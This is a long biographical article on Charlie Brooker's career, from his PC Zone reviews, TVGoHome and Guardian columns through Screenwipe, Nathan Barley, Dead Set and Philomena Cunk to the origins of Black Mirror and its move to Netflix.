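# Charlie Brooker's career, from games journalism and satire to Black Mirror

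## How did Brooker go from reviewing games to a national newspaper column?

Charlie Brooker (born 1971) is an English writer, satirist and television producer. Outside Britain, most people know him as the creator of Black Mirror, an anthology series (each episode has its own story, cast and setting) mostly about technology and its side effects. It began on Channel 4 in 2011 and later moved to Netflix. British audiences already knew him as a very rude television critic in the Guardian and the presenter of BBC review shows such as Screenwipe. Before that, he drew cartoons and reviewed computer games. He described his path to the screenwriter John August in *The One with Charlie Brooker* (2019) as "an odd kind of accidental career".

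Much of Brooker's career has depended on how British television buys its programmes. The BBC, funded mainly by a licence fee that households pay, makes some programmes itself and orders others from outside. Channel 4 is publicly owned but earns its money from advertising. Since its launch in 1982 it has bought nearly everything it shows from outside suppliers, and E4, the digital entertainment channel it opened in 2001, has done the same. These suppliers are independent production companies, which make programmes for broadcasters or streaming services and may keep the rights to them. Typically a company pitches an idea to a channel's commissioning editor, the channel pays for a script or a pilot, and if it likes the result it orders a series. The order can still fall through at a late stage. Brooker told August that a new head of Channel 4 disliked the script Black Mirror was about to start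 filming, and that losing it would have ended the whole series.

### Oink!, CeX and PC Zone

Brooker was a child when home computers first reached British shops. He recalled on the BBC radio programme Desert Island Discs that he had a ZX80, then saved and begged for a Spectrum, which he got in 1982 (Nintendo Life, 2018). He was attracted by the thought "that you could control an image on a television". Arcade machines appealed to him for similar reasons. In an interview excerpted in Rock Paper Shotgun's *The Very Best Of RPS 2013* (2013), he remembered going to the swimming pool with no money for the machines, fiddling with the joysticks during the demonstration sequence and convincing himself that he was playing.

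Before he became a writer, Brooker worked as a teenage cartoonist for Oink!, a British comic that ran from 1986 to 1988. He then took media studies at the Polytechnic of Central London, which became the University of Westminster in his final year, and left without a degree. According to Custom PC, the polytechnic would not accept his dissertation because its subject was video games. Brooker blamed himself, telling Rock Paper Shotgun in 2013, in stronger language, that he had messed it up. The two accounts could both be true, since he chose the subject.

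By then the comics that employed him had folded and he had no money. He took a job in the computer games department of Music and Video Exchange, a shop in Notting Hill Gate in west London. He then worked for CeX, a second-hand games and electronics retailer that opened near Tottenham Court Road in 1992 and now has about 380 British shops. In his own account, which Time Extension (2023) quotes, "a guy ended up going off to set up CEX", and when the people there found out that he was a cartoonist, "they'd get me to do cartoons for them". He also served in the first shop and designed the logo. Biographical summaries often list Brooker among the founders, but he doesn't describe himself as an owner or a partner in that account, so "early employee and illustrator" seems the safer description.

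The cartoons were magazine advertisements for CeX starring Toby, a games-mad boy who got into comic violence with an irritating sibling and then recommended the shop's prices. One of them, in the games magazine Edge, showed a dog with its head blown off. In 1998 Brooker telephoned Edge's editor, Jason Brookes, pretending to be a concerned parent, and demanded to know why the magazine had printed it. Time Extension's *That Time Charlie Brooker Rang EDGE To Complain About His Own Cartoon* recounts how the call got steadily sillier. When he heard that Edge had about 30,000 readers, Brooker dismissed it as "a parish magazine". He made a series of these calls, including to games publishers and McDonald's.

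The Toby strips also ran in PC Zone, a PC games magazine whose office was round the corner from the shop. Patrick McCarthy, who worked there, asked Brooker for some comic strips and then suggested that he write a review. Brooker said he did not think he was qualified, but he soon wrote a five-page review of System Shock, a science-fiction game set on a space station, for the November 1994 issue.

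Brooker has said that having five pages to fill about one computer game taught him to write. He told Hot Press (2013) that the job was "a really good education in a way", because he had to write a long feature about something abstract for a magazine whose main aim was to be irreverent and entertain its readers. "I got to write gibberish for pages and pages," he said. A critic trained this way learns to use the thing under review as material for a comic performance, which is a fair description of how Brooker later treated television.

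In his column "Sick Notes", Brooker insulted readers who wrote in, and the best letter won £50. He told Hot Press that he had missed only one print deadline in his life, for a humorous letters page from the same decade, quite possibly "Sick Notes". He had gone on holiday with the page half written, and somebody else finished it and added a homophobic joke. In 2013 it still annoyed him that "everyone was going to think I wrote it".

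In February 1998, Brooker's cartoon "Doctor Helmut Werstler's Cruelty Zoo" led many newsagents to pull the magazine from their shelves. It was a mock advertisement for a theme park where a German psychologist let children work off their violent impulses on animals instead of people. Doctored photographs showed children smashing monkeys' skulls with hammers and taking a chainsaw to an orang-utan. Brooker had aimed the joke at Tomb Raider, a series of games notorious at the time for the number of animals that its heroine, Lara Croft, kills. His first title was "Lara Croft's Cruelty Zoo", but it was dropped because of legal worries. Without her name, a newsagent leafing through the magazine would have seen the violence but not what the joke was about.

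Brooker wrote for PC Zone until the late 1990s and came back in 2008 to review Euro Truck Simulator for its 200th issue. The Black Mirror episode "Plaything" features the magazine.

### TVGoHome

By the end of the decade he was placing work wherever he could. The author's note on 4th Estate's *Charlie Brooker* page lists Loaded, Select, the Daily Telegraph and several others, along with a slot on BBC Radio One and a technology show on the small digital channel BBC Knowledge. He also had a website for his comic strips, which he seldom updated. He told Hot Press that he wanted something to put on it regularly, so he started TVGoHome, a spoof of the Radio Times, Britain's best-known television listings magazine. It came out fortnightly from 1999 to 2001, then occasionally until April 2003, and a technology newsletter called Need To Know helped it find readers. 4th Estate, which published the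 spin-off book, said the site got around 400,000 hits a month. The true audience was probably a good deal smaller, because publishers have reason to quote the largest figure available and "hits" could then mean files requested rather than people reading.

The satire depended on the layout of a Radio Times page, which gives a time, a title and a few lines of helpful, neutral summary. Brooker kept that format and tone but made the programmes monstrous. "Daily Mail Island", which ran through several editions in 2000, is a fictional reality show about ordinary people living on an island where the only media allowed is the Daily Mail, a right-wing newspaper. They become more irrational and brutal with each listing. They tie two teenage lovers together with sacks over their heads and beat them. They seal a boy caught masturbating into a coffin full of broken glass and dog mess and throw it off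 a cliff. Their speech shrinks to rhetorical questions and sarcastic snorts.

Brooker is mocking both the newspaper and television here. He treats an opinion, that the Mail makes its readers cruel, as an experiment with results, down to the islanders talking in what he took to be its house style. He writes the billing in the voice of a listings magazine, presenting all this as one more thing to watch after dinner. He doesn't have to say that a broadcaster would film anything, because readers infer it. The serial form helps, since every new edition implies that the previous outrage did well enough for the show to continue.

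The site's best-known invention was a fly-on-the-wall documentary, with an obscenity for a title, about a rich young idiot named Nathan Barley. The character later got his own sitcom. According to Strange Horizons, his name immediately became shorthand for a type of person, even among the people Brooker was parodying.

The book came out in 2001, and a sketch show on E4 followed that December. British Comedy Guide's *TV Go Home* page dates the first broadcast to 4 December and counts four episodes plus two compilations. Other accounts give 28 November and six episodes, possibly because they include the compilations. Brooker was one of six writers, and the cast included Catherine Tate. On a comedy forum, groovydude89 (2012) mentions a high-energy celebrity magazine show called Scorch and three giant puppets with enormous genitals. The material was hard to adapt because most of the humour on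 the page came from the contrast between the calm billing and the appalling programme it described, while a sketch has to show the programme itself.

Brooker later said he stopped writing TVGoHome partly because real television was becoming more absurd. Channels were now making shows that could have appeared unchanged in its listings, such as Touch the Truck, in which contestants tried to win a truck by keeping a hand on it for 24 hours.

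### Screen Burn

Brooker told Hot Press that offers from the Guardian and from television came because of TVGoHome, the site of fake television listings that had made his name. Strange Horizons likewise calls the site his calling card. Long before TVGoHome closed, Jim Shelley gave up the television column in the Guide, the Guardian's Saturday listings supplement, and Brooker took it over. His column, Screen Burn, ran from 2000 to 2010.

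Brooker promised that the BBC Four show that grew out of the column would be "a juvenile parade of insults and unpleasant imagery loosely masquerading as analysis", as quoted by TV Cream, and the description also fits the column. Its insults were mostly similes, and the good ones are oddly exact. *Screen Burned* (2010), a blog post about the end of the column, collects several: the talent-show judge Nigel Lythgoe was "Eric Idle watching a dog drown", and the politician Ann Widdecombe had "a face like a haunted cave in Poland". Neither comparison has anything to do with what these people did on screen, and the second is funnier because it says where the cave is.

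Brooker's reviews contained more analysis than he let on. British Comedy Guide's clippings include part of his March 2002 review of the sitcom All About Me, which is ordinary and competent apart from a simile about gags that "lie around like dying soldiers on a battleground". Brooker first grants that bad sitcoms are common, so being bad doesn't set this one apart. He follows the simile with evidence, a feeble exchange about a boy who supports Manchester United and therefore cannot like football. He then makes his main point, which is about the programme's construction. He says it is unique because it keeps stopping for "poignant" interludes.

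A column from December 2001 uses irony instead. Looking back on the year, Brooker discussed the Brass Eye special, a Channel 4 satire of the media panic over paedophilia that had also caused an uproar. He wrote that several viewers were upset, but luckily the press gave their views "an effective airing in the form of unintelligible pandemonium". The sentence sounds sincere until its last two words. Brooker had a stake in the matter because he had been one of the special's writers.

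Brooker could also be generous. Clippings at British Comedy Guide show that in August 2002 he told readers Peter Kay's Phoenix Nights was "fantastic", and later that month he enjoyed a programme of Peter Sellers's home movies. Faber collected the columns as a book in December 2004, and the blurb on British Comedy Guide's *Charlie Brooker's Screenwipe* page advertised the book's cruelty.

On 23 October 2004, six weeks before the book appeared, Brooker ended a Guardian column about George W. Bush and the coming election with a joke that named the men who shot Lincoln, Kennedy and Reagan and asked, "where are you now that we need you?" The Guardian was already unpopular with American conservatives that autumn because of Operation Clark County, a scheme to cut Bush's vote by persuading people in a swing state to oppose him. *Bush vs Guardian* (Griffith Review, 2006) tells the history of that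 scheme. The Drudge Report, a widely read American news site, picked up Brooker's joke. *A lesson for our blogging times* (Nosemonkey, 2004) noted at the time that a line from a throwaway listings magazine was now being treated as the Guardian advocating the assassination of the president. The paper took the column off its website and published an apology by Brooker, which it endorsed.

In a February 2007 column, Brooker explained that he had been "recycling a very old tasteless joke", a variant of graffiti he had first seen in the Thatcher years, and that death threats had filled his inbox. He compared it to telling a rude joke at a dinner party and learning that he had molested the host's children. The explanation is believable. Regular readers of the Guide knew that its television critic wished horrible things on everybody, but someone arriving by a link from Drudge knew only that a foreign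 newspaper, already trying to sway the election, had printed the sentence.

The paper gave him more space after the affair. In late 2005 he began a second column, "Supposing", in the daily supplement G2, where he explored what-if questions. By October 2006 it had grown into a full page on Mondays, with new TVGoHome listings and "Ignopedia", an encyclopedia supposedly written by one badly informed person instead of Wikipedia's thousands. The British Press Awards named him Columnist of the Year in 2009, and Press Gazette reported the citation as "entertaining and wonderfully surreal".

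Brooker gave up Screen Burn in October 2010. In his farewell, which British Comedy Guide lists under the title "Why I'm calling time on Screen Burn", he explained that he now made television and mixed with people who made it, and found it increasingly hard to judge them. He was also embarrassed, because he had begun to meet his targets. In a passage that *Screen Burned* quotes, he admitted that "the ruder I'd been, the warmer and more pleasant they appeared". One of them, a woman called Saskia whose face he had written "could advertise war", turned out to be lovely.

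Three years later he put it more plainly to Hot Press. He said he had written the early columns as an outsider who assumed nobody was reading, and that carrying on in that vein once he had his own shows "would feel like bullying". Learning how hard it is to talk to a camera had also made him sympathetic, which was "deadly if you're trying to write something vicious". He was less of an outsider than he suggested, since by the end of 2001 he had already written for two Channel 4 comedies and had a series on E4. But he became better known over the decade, and his insults carried more weight as a result.

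Not every reader forgave him. PopMatters' *How TV Ruined Charlie Brooker* called the farewell an "(almost) sick-inducing apology" from someone who had been counted on to see through vacuous television people. Grace Dent, who had often stood in for him, took over the column. Brooker wrote his other Guardian column weekly until 2013, when he cut it to once a month because he could no longer be bothered to have that many opinions. His last comment piece for the paper appeared in May 2015.

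## What did he make for television besides Black Mirror?

Brooker's first television credits date from 1999, the year before he took over Screen Burn. He told August that all his television work until 2008 was comedy. Much of it imitated the look of factual programmes, such as news reports, reviews and history documentaries. He kept working with the same few people, and several of his colleagues from the 2000s were still working with him in 2026.

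### The 11 O'Clock Show, Brass Eye and Zeppotron

Brooker wrote for The 11 O'Clock Show, a late-night topical comedy that ran on Channel 4 from 1998 to 2000. People mostly remember it for Ali G, a dim youth in a tracksuit. Sacha Baron Cohen played him in interviews with politicians and professors who thought he was real.

In 2001 Brooker helped write the Brass Eye special, and that December he mocked the press coverage of it in his column. Brass Eye was Chris Morris's parody of current affairs television. Morris played a stern, overexcited anchorman and persuaded public figures to support campaigns against things he had made up. The original series, in 1997, had already caused Channel 4 a good deal of trouble. An academic paper on the programme, *The Sickest Television Show Ever*, recounts that the channel's chief executive, Michael Grade, asked for many edits and rescheduled it. The last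 episode contained a single-frame obscene message about him and a mock news item about a musical starring the serial killer Peter Sutcliffe, on day release from Broadmoor.

The 2001 special used the same method to cover paedophilia. Celebrities looked into the camera and read out nonsensical warnings. One of them, the disc jockey Neil Fox, said that paedophiles share more genes with crabs than with other people. The special mocked famous people who would lend their authority to a cause without listening to what they were saying, and the joke only worked because they didn't know about it.

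Brooker was also a creative director of Zeppotron, a comedy production company within the Endemol group. Endemol made the British version of Big Brother, in which strangers live in a house full of cameras and viewers vote them out. Brooker regularly insulted the contestants as the Guardian's television critic while working for the same group as the people who chose them. The connection helped when he wanted to set a zombie story in the Big Brother house.

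### Nathan Barley

Brooker and Morris next wrote a sitcom about Nathan Barley, the rich young idiot from TVGoHome. It ran for six episodes on Channel 4 from 11 February 2005. LinkMachineGo's *Nathan Barley Ten Years Later* (2015) quotes Brooker's account of the character's origin from a Guardian feature. The original Nathan had nothing to do with Shoreditch, the fashionable part of east London where the sitcom is set, and Brooker had never been there. He was thinking of "moneyed young guys who claimed to be working in television" while their parents supported them. Morris had been secretly writing listings for TVGoHome. Around 2000 he suggested a show about Nathan and Shoreditch's art and club scene, and they talked about it for years before they made it.

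In the sitcom, Nathan (Nicholas Burns) calls himself a "self-facilitating media node". He runs a website called Trashbat.co.ck, registered in the Cook Islands for its suffix, where he posts videos of the pranks he plays on people. His opposite is Dan Ashcroft (Julian Barratt), a depressed journalist on the style magazine Sugar Ape, whose editor spells his name "Jonatton Yeah?", including the question mark. Dan writes an article attacking the rise of the idiots, but the people it attacks adore it and make him their hero because none of them thinks it is about them.

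The slang and haircuts got most of the attention, but Brooker and Morris were at least as hard on the people who look down on Nathan. Dan despises everyone at Sugar Ape but lacks the energy to leave. His sister Claire wants to make serious documentaries, and The Independent's *TV Choice* preview quoted her boast, "I've already filmed a choir of junkies". Like Nathan, she uses people for footage, though in better taste. Nathan had become milder since the listings. The Sundae's *Swift as Jackass* (2020) describes him as merely insufferable by the time he reached the screen, and an audience probably couldn't tolerate anyone worse for six weeks.

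Even so, Nathan Barley lost most of its audience. The first episode drew 1.2 million viewers, and Chortle's *It's Barley seen* (2005) reported that the third drew 700,000, or three per cent of the people watching television at the time. It was Channel 4's second-worst Friday night in a decade. The Friday Night Project, which followed at 10.30pm, drew 1.6 million, so the late hour doesn't explain the low figure. By the fifth episode, according to The Sundae, Nathan Barley was down to 500,000.

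Reviewers of *Nathan Barley* were more disappointed than hostile. The day after the first episode, TJ Worthington wrote for Off The Telly that it was neither spectacular nor appalling and "simply fails to do what it clearly set out to do", in a review excerpted on British Comedy Guide's page for the show. Caitlin Moran of The Times called it unfocused. She suspected this was because Brooker and Morris had spent three years researching the people of Hoxton, next door to Shoreditch, and discovered that they shared those people's obsessions: new technology, unlistenable music, silly slang and the limits of what you can joke about. Her theory is a good one, since Brooker had made his name with a website full of obscene jokes.

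The show's reputation has since improved much. The Guardian was recommending it as a box set by 2011, and Boing Boing (2015) thought the things it mocked had only become riper for mockery. Timms (2016) pointed out that *Nathan Barley* arrived a year after Facebook and a year before Twitter, when some critics thought the joke too local to travel beyond Shoreditch. YouTube opened to the public later in 2005. A man who films himself tormenting a colleague for an internet audience, as Barley does, might have made a career of it ten years later.

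Brooker and Morris were copying people they had seen, so admirers who often call the show prophetic are being a little generous. But they changed the character from the idler of the listings, who lived off his parents, to a maker of online videos, and the idler would have dated much faster. The revival also has sceptics. In a 2020 reassessment excerpted on British Comedy Guide's *Charlie Condou* page, Alex Finch advised anyone with fond memories to watch only the first four episodes.

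### The Wipe programmes

Zeppotron produced Screenwipe, which began in March 2006 on BBC Four, the BBC's small channel for arts and documentaries. Brooker sat in his living room with a remote control and a laptop, watched television and swore at it. Readers of Screen Burn knew the insults already, but now he could also show clips and alter them. He thought Dragons' Den, a series in which inventors ask rich people for money, resembled organised crime, so he played the trumpet solo from The Godfather over its dialogue. A columnist could make the same comparison, but Screenwipe's viewers could also notice how much of a scene's meaning comes from the music.

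Between the clips, Brooker explained how television gets made and what it costs. Members of the crew acted out the examples, and the director, Al Campbell, played a half-witted pundit called Barry Shitpeas. Most editions also had a slot for something Brooker liked. He devoted one extended episode in 2008 to interviews with television writers, including Russell T Davies, who had revived Doctor Who.

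Newswipe (2009 to 2010) gave the news the same treatment. Its most famous segment, "How to Report the News", is a television report in which Brooker describes each part as he performs it. It starts with a dull shot of a significant location. He walks towards the camera, making a hand gesture every other sentence, then stops and asks a question. Filler footage follows, which he says gives viewers something to look at while he talks. The picture slows down and turns black and white, and facts appear on it in large letters. Members of the public give their opinions. The report has no subject, but it still looks much like a real one. About 330,000 people saw the episode on BBC Four in January 2010, and the clip later got more than two and a half million views on YouTube.

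Brooker also used this kind of editing for serious material. The first episode of Newswipe covered the reporting of a school shooting in Winnenden, Germany. Park Dietz, a forensic psychiatrist, said that broadcasters who didn't want to encourage the next killer should not open with sirens, show photographs of the gunman, lead with the number of dead or cover the story round the clock. The programme cut between his instructions and news bulletins doing exactly these things. The sequence has hardly a joke in it, and it is probably the most persuasive media criticism Brooker has put on television.

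He made a single Gameswipe in 2009, about video games, and then moved to the larger BBC Two with How TV Ruined Your Life (2011) and Weekly Wipe (2013 to 2015). Weekly Wipe was closer to an American topical comedy such as The Daily Show, with other performers contributing. He also made a review of each year from 2006 to 2016. The last, 2016 Wipe, won the 2017 award for comedy and comedy entertainment from BAFTA, the British academy for film and television. Brooker was too busy to make another in December 2017. In May 2020 he returned with Antiviral Wipe, 45 minutes on the news coverage of Covid-19 and the public's reaction to it. The format needed little change for lockdown because it had always shown him indoors, shouting at a screen.

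### Dead Set

Dead Set was Brooker's first television drama. E4 showed its five episodes on consecutive nights in October 2008, finishing on Halloween. Brooker wrote it, Yann Demange directed it, and Brooker and Annabel Jones were the executive producers. Brooker had the idea in 2004 while watching the American thriller 24, because he thought its ridiculous waves of terrorists might as well be zombies.

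The outbreak reaches the Big Brother studio on the night of a live eviction. Zombies kill the crowd and most of the crew, but the contestants are sealed inside the house and only wonder why Big Brother has stopped talking to them. Kelly (Jaime Winstone), a junior member of the crew, escapes through the passages behind the two-way mirrors into the house, where the contestants assume she is a new arrival. Patrick, the show's bullying producer, also survives the initial attack and goes on manipulating people with what they have confided in the Diary Room, the booth where contestants talk to the production team. Nobody gets out alive, and in the last scene Kelly is a zombie whose blank stare is still being broadcast live to televisions across the country.

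Since Endemol owned both Zeppotron and Big Brother, Brooker could use the real programme in Dead Set. On 18 July 2008, during a real Big Brother eviction, the crew also filmed the "eviction" of one of the actors in front of the same audience. Davina McCall, Big Brother's presenter, played herself, first alive and then as a zombie. Several former contestants appeared, including Saskia Howard-Clarke, presumably the Saskia whose face Brooker had once said could advertise war. The first episode had nearly 1.5 million viewers on E4, more than Nathan Barley had on Channel 4, and BAFTA nominated the serial for its drama award.

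Brooker told August that Dead Set was "kind of like a prototype Black Mirror", because it has "an absurd premise that we then play straight". The TVGoHome sketch show had suffered from having to act out what the written listings could simply state in a deadpan tone. In Dead Set, nobody performs as if the premise were a joke. Demange shot it as a horror story and filmed the first night's house scenes on the same sort of video as Big Brother, so the production itself is deadpan, as the listings page had been. Dead Set resembles Black Mirror in that method, since its story has no invented technology, only a television programme that everyone watching already knew.

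### Philomena Cunk

Philomena Cunk, the ill-informed presenter played by Diane Morgan, began as a response to complaints about an accent, Brooker told Wisconsin Public Radio in the interview *Charlie Brooker on the universe of 'Black Mirror'*. Al Campbell played a moronic pundit in his own working-class London accent, and some viewers accused Brooker's show of sneering at working men. Brooker decided to add a posh idiot for balance. Morgan auditioned in a posh voice, then asked to try her own Bolton accent, which became Cunk's.

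Cunk first appeared on Weekly Wipe in 2013, summing up the week's stories in sketches of about 90 seconds. Brooker then had her make short reports and interview experts. Cunk on Shakespeare and Cunk on Christmas followed in 2016, and the five-part Cunk on Britain in 2018. Cunk on Earth (2022), which Netflix co-produced, made her known in the United States, and Cunk on Life came out at the end of 2024. All of them imitate grand BBC documentaries, with Cunk walking around ruins and explaining civilisation while getting the names wrong.

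Before the interviews, a producer and a team of researchers make a wish list of topics and talk to possible guests on Zoom. Brooker then chooses a mixture of guests. He likes people who are "slightly scary" and can keep a straight face, though those who smile and look bewildered in the right way are useful too. The production team tells the guests that Cunk is a comedy character and asks them to treat her very seriously. Brooker stays away from the recordings because he would either laugh or squirm. He says Morgan doesn't mind asking a stupid question and then leaving a long silence that the expert has to fill.

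Sepinwall (2026) gives a different history in *'Cunk on Cinema' smartly asks stupid movie questions*, writing that most of the early interviewees assumed Cunk was real and went along with her out of politeness. Brooker told WPR, "We weren't hoodwinking people", and contrasted the show with Ali G, whom he loves. Brooker's account is the better evidence because he ran the programme, although he has an obvious reason to prefer it. A historian could also have agreed to a comedy interview without knowing what would happen in it.

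Ali G's victims and the celebrities on Brass Eye embarrassed themselves by being fooled, whereas Philomena Cunk is the fool in her interviews, and the experts she questions know what they are talking about. Brooker connects her with people who will dismiss a lifetime's study because they have watched a YouTube video. He finds that terrifying in real life but funny in Cunk.

Cunk on Cinema, the newest series, arrived on Netflix on 15 November 2026. It runs for 90 minutes in total, but the BBC and Netflix divide it differently. Beyond The Joke's *First Look At Philomena Cunk in Cunk on Cinema* (2026) lists three half-hour episodes for BBC Two and the BBC's streaming service, iPlayer. Welch (2026), in *Diane Morgan's 'Cunk on Cinema' Follow-Up to Feature Michael Bay, Benedict Cumberbatch*, also told American readers to expect three parts. But the press release from Netflix (2026), which shows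 the series outside Britain and Ireland, lists six 15-minute episodes.

Brooker leads the writers of Cunk on Cinema, and Campbell directs. Jason Hazeley, Joel Morris and Ben Caudell, who wrote Cunk on Britain with Brooker, are on a team that now includes at least seven other writers, Morgan among them. House of Tomorrow, the label Brooker ran with Jones, made Cunk on Britain, but Cunk on Cinema comes from Pacesetter Productions, the company of the American producer Jessica Rhoades. She is an executive producer along with Brooker, Morgan and Sam Ward. Jones, who was an executive producer of Cunk on Britain, is not listed as one this time.

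The series has 23 experts, including the directors Michael Bay and Mark Cousins and the actor Benedict Cumberbatch. The A.V. Club's *In Cunk On Cinema, Hollywood's past—and future—are just an excuse* (2026) gave it an A-minus. The reviewer enjoyed mispronunciations such as "Batship Pumpkin" for Battleship Potemkin, and singled out an interview with Steven E. de Souza, who co-wrote Die Hard. Cunk keeps showing him poor AI-generated videos and tells him that she is now as much a filmmaker as he is. But the reviewer found few pointed observations about the state of the film business, and called the series "relentlessly funny" but not especially sharp.

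The Irish Times' *Cunk on Cinema on BBC Two* (2026) was much less enthusiastic. It found the series oddly useful as a primer on cinema but less successful as a comedy, and argued that the joke of giving a "thick" person a television show "isn't ageing particularly well", much like Ali G. The comparison is not quite fair, because Ali G relied on guests not recognising him, and Cunk doesn't depend on a hoax. Fame has still changed her interviews. Sepinwall, who liked the series, says that guests now usually know what they're in for, and compares the results to improvisation games in which one partner is much better than the other. An expert who is playing along is less interesting to watch than one who is sincerely trying to answer. The monologues don't have this problem, and Cunk can probably continue for some time if Brooker's team can keep writing them at this rate.

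### A Touch of Cloth and Blackmere

While making the first Black Mirror episodes, Brooker also worked on A Touch of Cloth, a police spoof that Sky showed from 2012 to 2014. Speaking to August, he compared it to The Naked Gun and called it and Black Mirror polar opposites. John Hannah played the hard-drinking detective Jack Cloth, and Suranne Jones played his colleague Anne Oldman, whose name is a pun on "an old man". Bleeding Cool wrote that the show "gleefully skewered every British cop show cliché imaginable".

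Brooker has now returned to police shows. In September 2025 Netflix announced an untitled four-part detective series that it described as "profoundly serious". The announcement, *Charlie Brooker Announces New Crime Thriller Series* (Hatchett and Zamora, 2025), quoted him as saying, "I've dreamt of providing a quote ever since I was a young foetus". A year later the series was called Blackmere, and Netflix admitted that it was a comedy. *Game of Thrones and Bank of Dave favourites star in first look* (Berry, 2026) clarified that it was not a Black Mirror spin-off.

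Paddy Considine plays John Blackmere, a tormented detective who leaves the rainy northern city of Bleakford for London to avenge his dead partner and catch a ritualistic serial killer "before they run out of victims". Rory Kinnear, Georgina Campbell and Lena Headey also appear. Caudell, Hazeley and Morris are among Brooker's co-writers again, with Daniel Maier and Emer Kenny. This time both Rhoades and Annabel Jones are executive producers. Beyond The Joke's *Charlie Brooker Gets Seriously Absurd In New Netflix Crime Thriller Blackmere* (2026) quotes Netflix's warning that the series "contains blood and frowning" and gives the release date as early 2027.

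## How did Black Mirror begin, and who has owned it?

After Dead Set, Brooker went back to comedy about the news with Newswipe, but he wanted to write more drama. As a boy he had liked series that told a new story every week. In Television Academy's *A Twilight Zone for the 21st Century* (2015), he named The Twilight Zone, Tales of the Unexpected and Hammer House of Horror. The two British series had nasty twists and plain horror. The Twilight Zone, which ran in the United States from 1959 to 1964, interested him because its creator, Rod Serling, had found that networks and sponsors would let him write about racism or political witch-hunts if he moved them to an invented world. Brooker concluded that the series had really been about "the contemporary worries of the day", and he thought the equivalent worry now was technology.

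In a Guardian article quoted in WNYC Studios' *A Paranoid Reflection Of Our Digital Age*, Brooker described the black mirror of the title as "the cold, shiny screen of a TV, a monitor, a smartphone". When the screen is off, it dimly reflects the face of whoever looks at it. The title suits the series because the gadgets in it usually work as advertised, and the trouble comes from the people using or selling them.

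Brooker developed the idea with Annabel Jones, a Welsh producer who had studied development economics before going into television. She was an executive at Endemol when they began working together at Zeppotron. On Black Mirror he writes and she produces, but their roles overlap. Many episodes begin as a what-if idea, often one that made him laugh, which he talks through with her. He then writes what he calls a "vomit draft", which he says is always terrible, and her criticism can change the script a great deal. Both follow the filming and editing, look for holes in the logic and fuss over details such as the menus on an imaginary phone.

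Channel 4 had money for dramas like Black Mirror because it had dropped Big Brother in 2010 and promised to spend the savings on original one-off dramas. Tom Sutcliffe of The Independent recalled that promise in a December 2011 review, excerpted by British Comedy Guide, and offered "a cautious apology" in case he had been cynical about it. A little of the money went back to Endemol, the producer of Big Brother, through its company Zeppotron.

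### "The National Anthem"

When the new head of Channel 4 turned down the script that was about to start filming, Brooker replaced it with "The National Anthem", which aired as the first episode on 4 December 2011. Somebody kidnaps Princess Susannah, a popular young royal, and threatens to kill her unless the prime minister has sex with a pig on live television at four o'clock that afternoon. The episode has no invented technology, and nothing in it is unlikely apart from this premise. Brooker works out how a government, the press and the public would behave, and rules out the prime minister's alternatives one at a time.

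The prime minister, Michael Callow (Rory Kinnear), orders a news blackout. But the kidnapper has put the ransom video on YouTube, people have copied it, and foreign channels are covering it, so the British channels break the blackout. Callow's staff then hire a pornographic actor, planning to add Callow's face digitally. Somebody photographs the actor and posts the picture online. The kidnapper sends a news channel a severed finger in punishment, and the public, which had been on Callow's side, now expects him to comply. Armed police raid the building where they think the princess is, but find a decoy. With no time left, an adviser warns Callow that nobody can guarantee his family's safety if he refuses.

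Callow goes through with it. People in pubs and hospitals cheer at first, then look sick, but they keep watching. After the broadcast, Brooker reveals that the kidnapper had released the princess half an hour before it began. She was wandering through London, where the streets were empty because everyone was indoors watching. The kidnapper was an artist who had cut off his own finger, and he hangs himself. A year later, Callow is more popular than before, but his wife is affectionate only in front of cameras.

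A review in Overland, an Australian literary magazine, praised the outcome as "both shocking and totally predictable". This is accurate, because each failed escape is plausible, and by the end a ridiculous event seems to be the only thing that could happen. Rhizome's *The Twilight Zone for the Facebook Age*, written the day after the broadcast, was less favourable. Its reviewer thought rolling news and social media were unambitious targets and suspected that Brooker mostly wanted to test television's limits. The targets were familiar to anyone who had seen Newswipe. The empty streets are new, though, and they make the audience partly responsible, because anyone who had gone outside might have found the princess in time.

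The first season also included "Fifteen Million Merits", which Brooker wrote with Konnie Huq, and "The Entire History of You", by Jesse Armstrong, who later created Succession. The season won the International Emmy for best TV movie or mini-series in 2012. A second season of three episodes followed in February 2013, and a Christmas special, "White Christmas", aired in December 2014.

### The move to Netflix

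Channel 4 had shown only seven episodes in three years. Netflix began streaming them in the United States at the end of 2014, and within six weeks, according to the WNYC Studios presenter Brooke Gladstone, Black Mirror had "enraptured the Internet literati". In September 2015 Netflix ordered 12 new episodes, which it later divided into two seasons of six. Brooker called Netflix "the most fitting platform imaginable", according to SiliconANGLE (2016).

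Channel 4 still hoped to show the new episodes first in Britain, but in March 2016 Netflix outbid it for those rights too. Jay Hunt, the channel's chief creative officer, complained that a publicly owned broadcaster had taken the risk of backing a dangerous idea, only for the programme to go to the highest bidder. Channel 4 had taken that risk, but it had bought only the right to show Black Mirror, so Endemol was free to sell new episodes elsewhere. According to press reports, Netflix paid about $40 million, which is a little over $3 million an episode.

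The Netflix episodes looked more expensive and varied more in length and form. On Channel 4, Brooker had written towards each advertisement break, partly to keep himself going and partly to leave viewers with a cliffhanger. Netflix had no breaks and no fixed time slot. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Black Mirror* entry lists running times of 41 to 89 minutes for episodes up to 2019. Both extremes were Netflix episodes. "Metalhead", a black-and-white chase, was the shortest, and "Hated in the Nation", a police thriller, was the longest. More of the stories were also set in America or had American leads.

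"San Junipero" (2016) was the first script Brooker wrote for Netflix, and he used it to try a different tone. Yorkie, a shy woman, meets the outgoing Kelly in a nightclub in a Californian beach town in 1987. They spend a night together, and then Kelly avoids her. Yorkie looks for her in other years, and viewers gradually learn that the town is a simulation. Old people can visit for a few hours a week, and the dying can choose to have their minds stay there after death.

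Outside the simulation, Yorkie has been paralysed since a car crash at 21, and Kelly is old and terminally ill. Yorkie wants to die and move to San Junipero for good. Kelly marries her to give the legal consent that Yorkie's family refuses, but does not plan to stay there herself. Her husband refused to go because their daughter had died before it existed, and Kelly feels that joining Yorkie would betray them both. After a furious argument she changes her mind, and the couple drive off to Belinda Carlisle's "Heaven Is a Place on Earth" while a robot arm stores their minds in a room full of servers.

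Callow ends up with no choice, whereas Kelly could reasonably decide either way. "San Junipero" is also more positive about technology. The simulation does what its makers promise, and it gives Yorkie the life she missed. The servers leave some viewers uneasy, since a company now runs the afterlife and somebody presumably has to keep paying for it, but Brooker has said he meant the ending to be happy.

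"San Junipero" won the Primetime Emmy for outstanding television movie in 2017. "USS Callister", about a programmer who torments digital copies of his colleagues in a private space adventure, won it in 2018, and Bandersnatch won it in 2019, Black Mirror's third win in a row.

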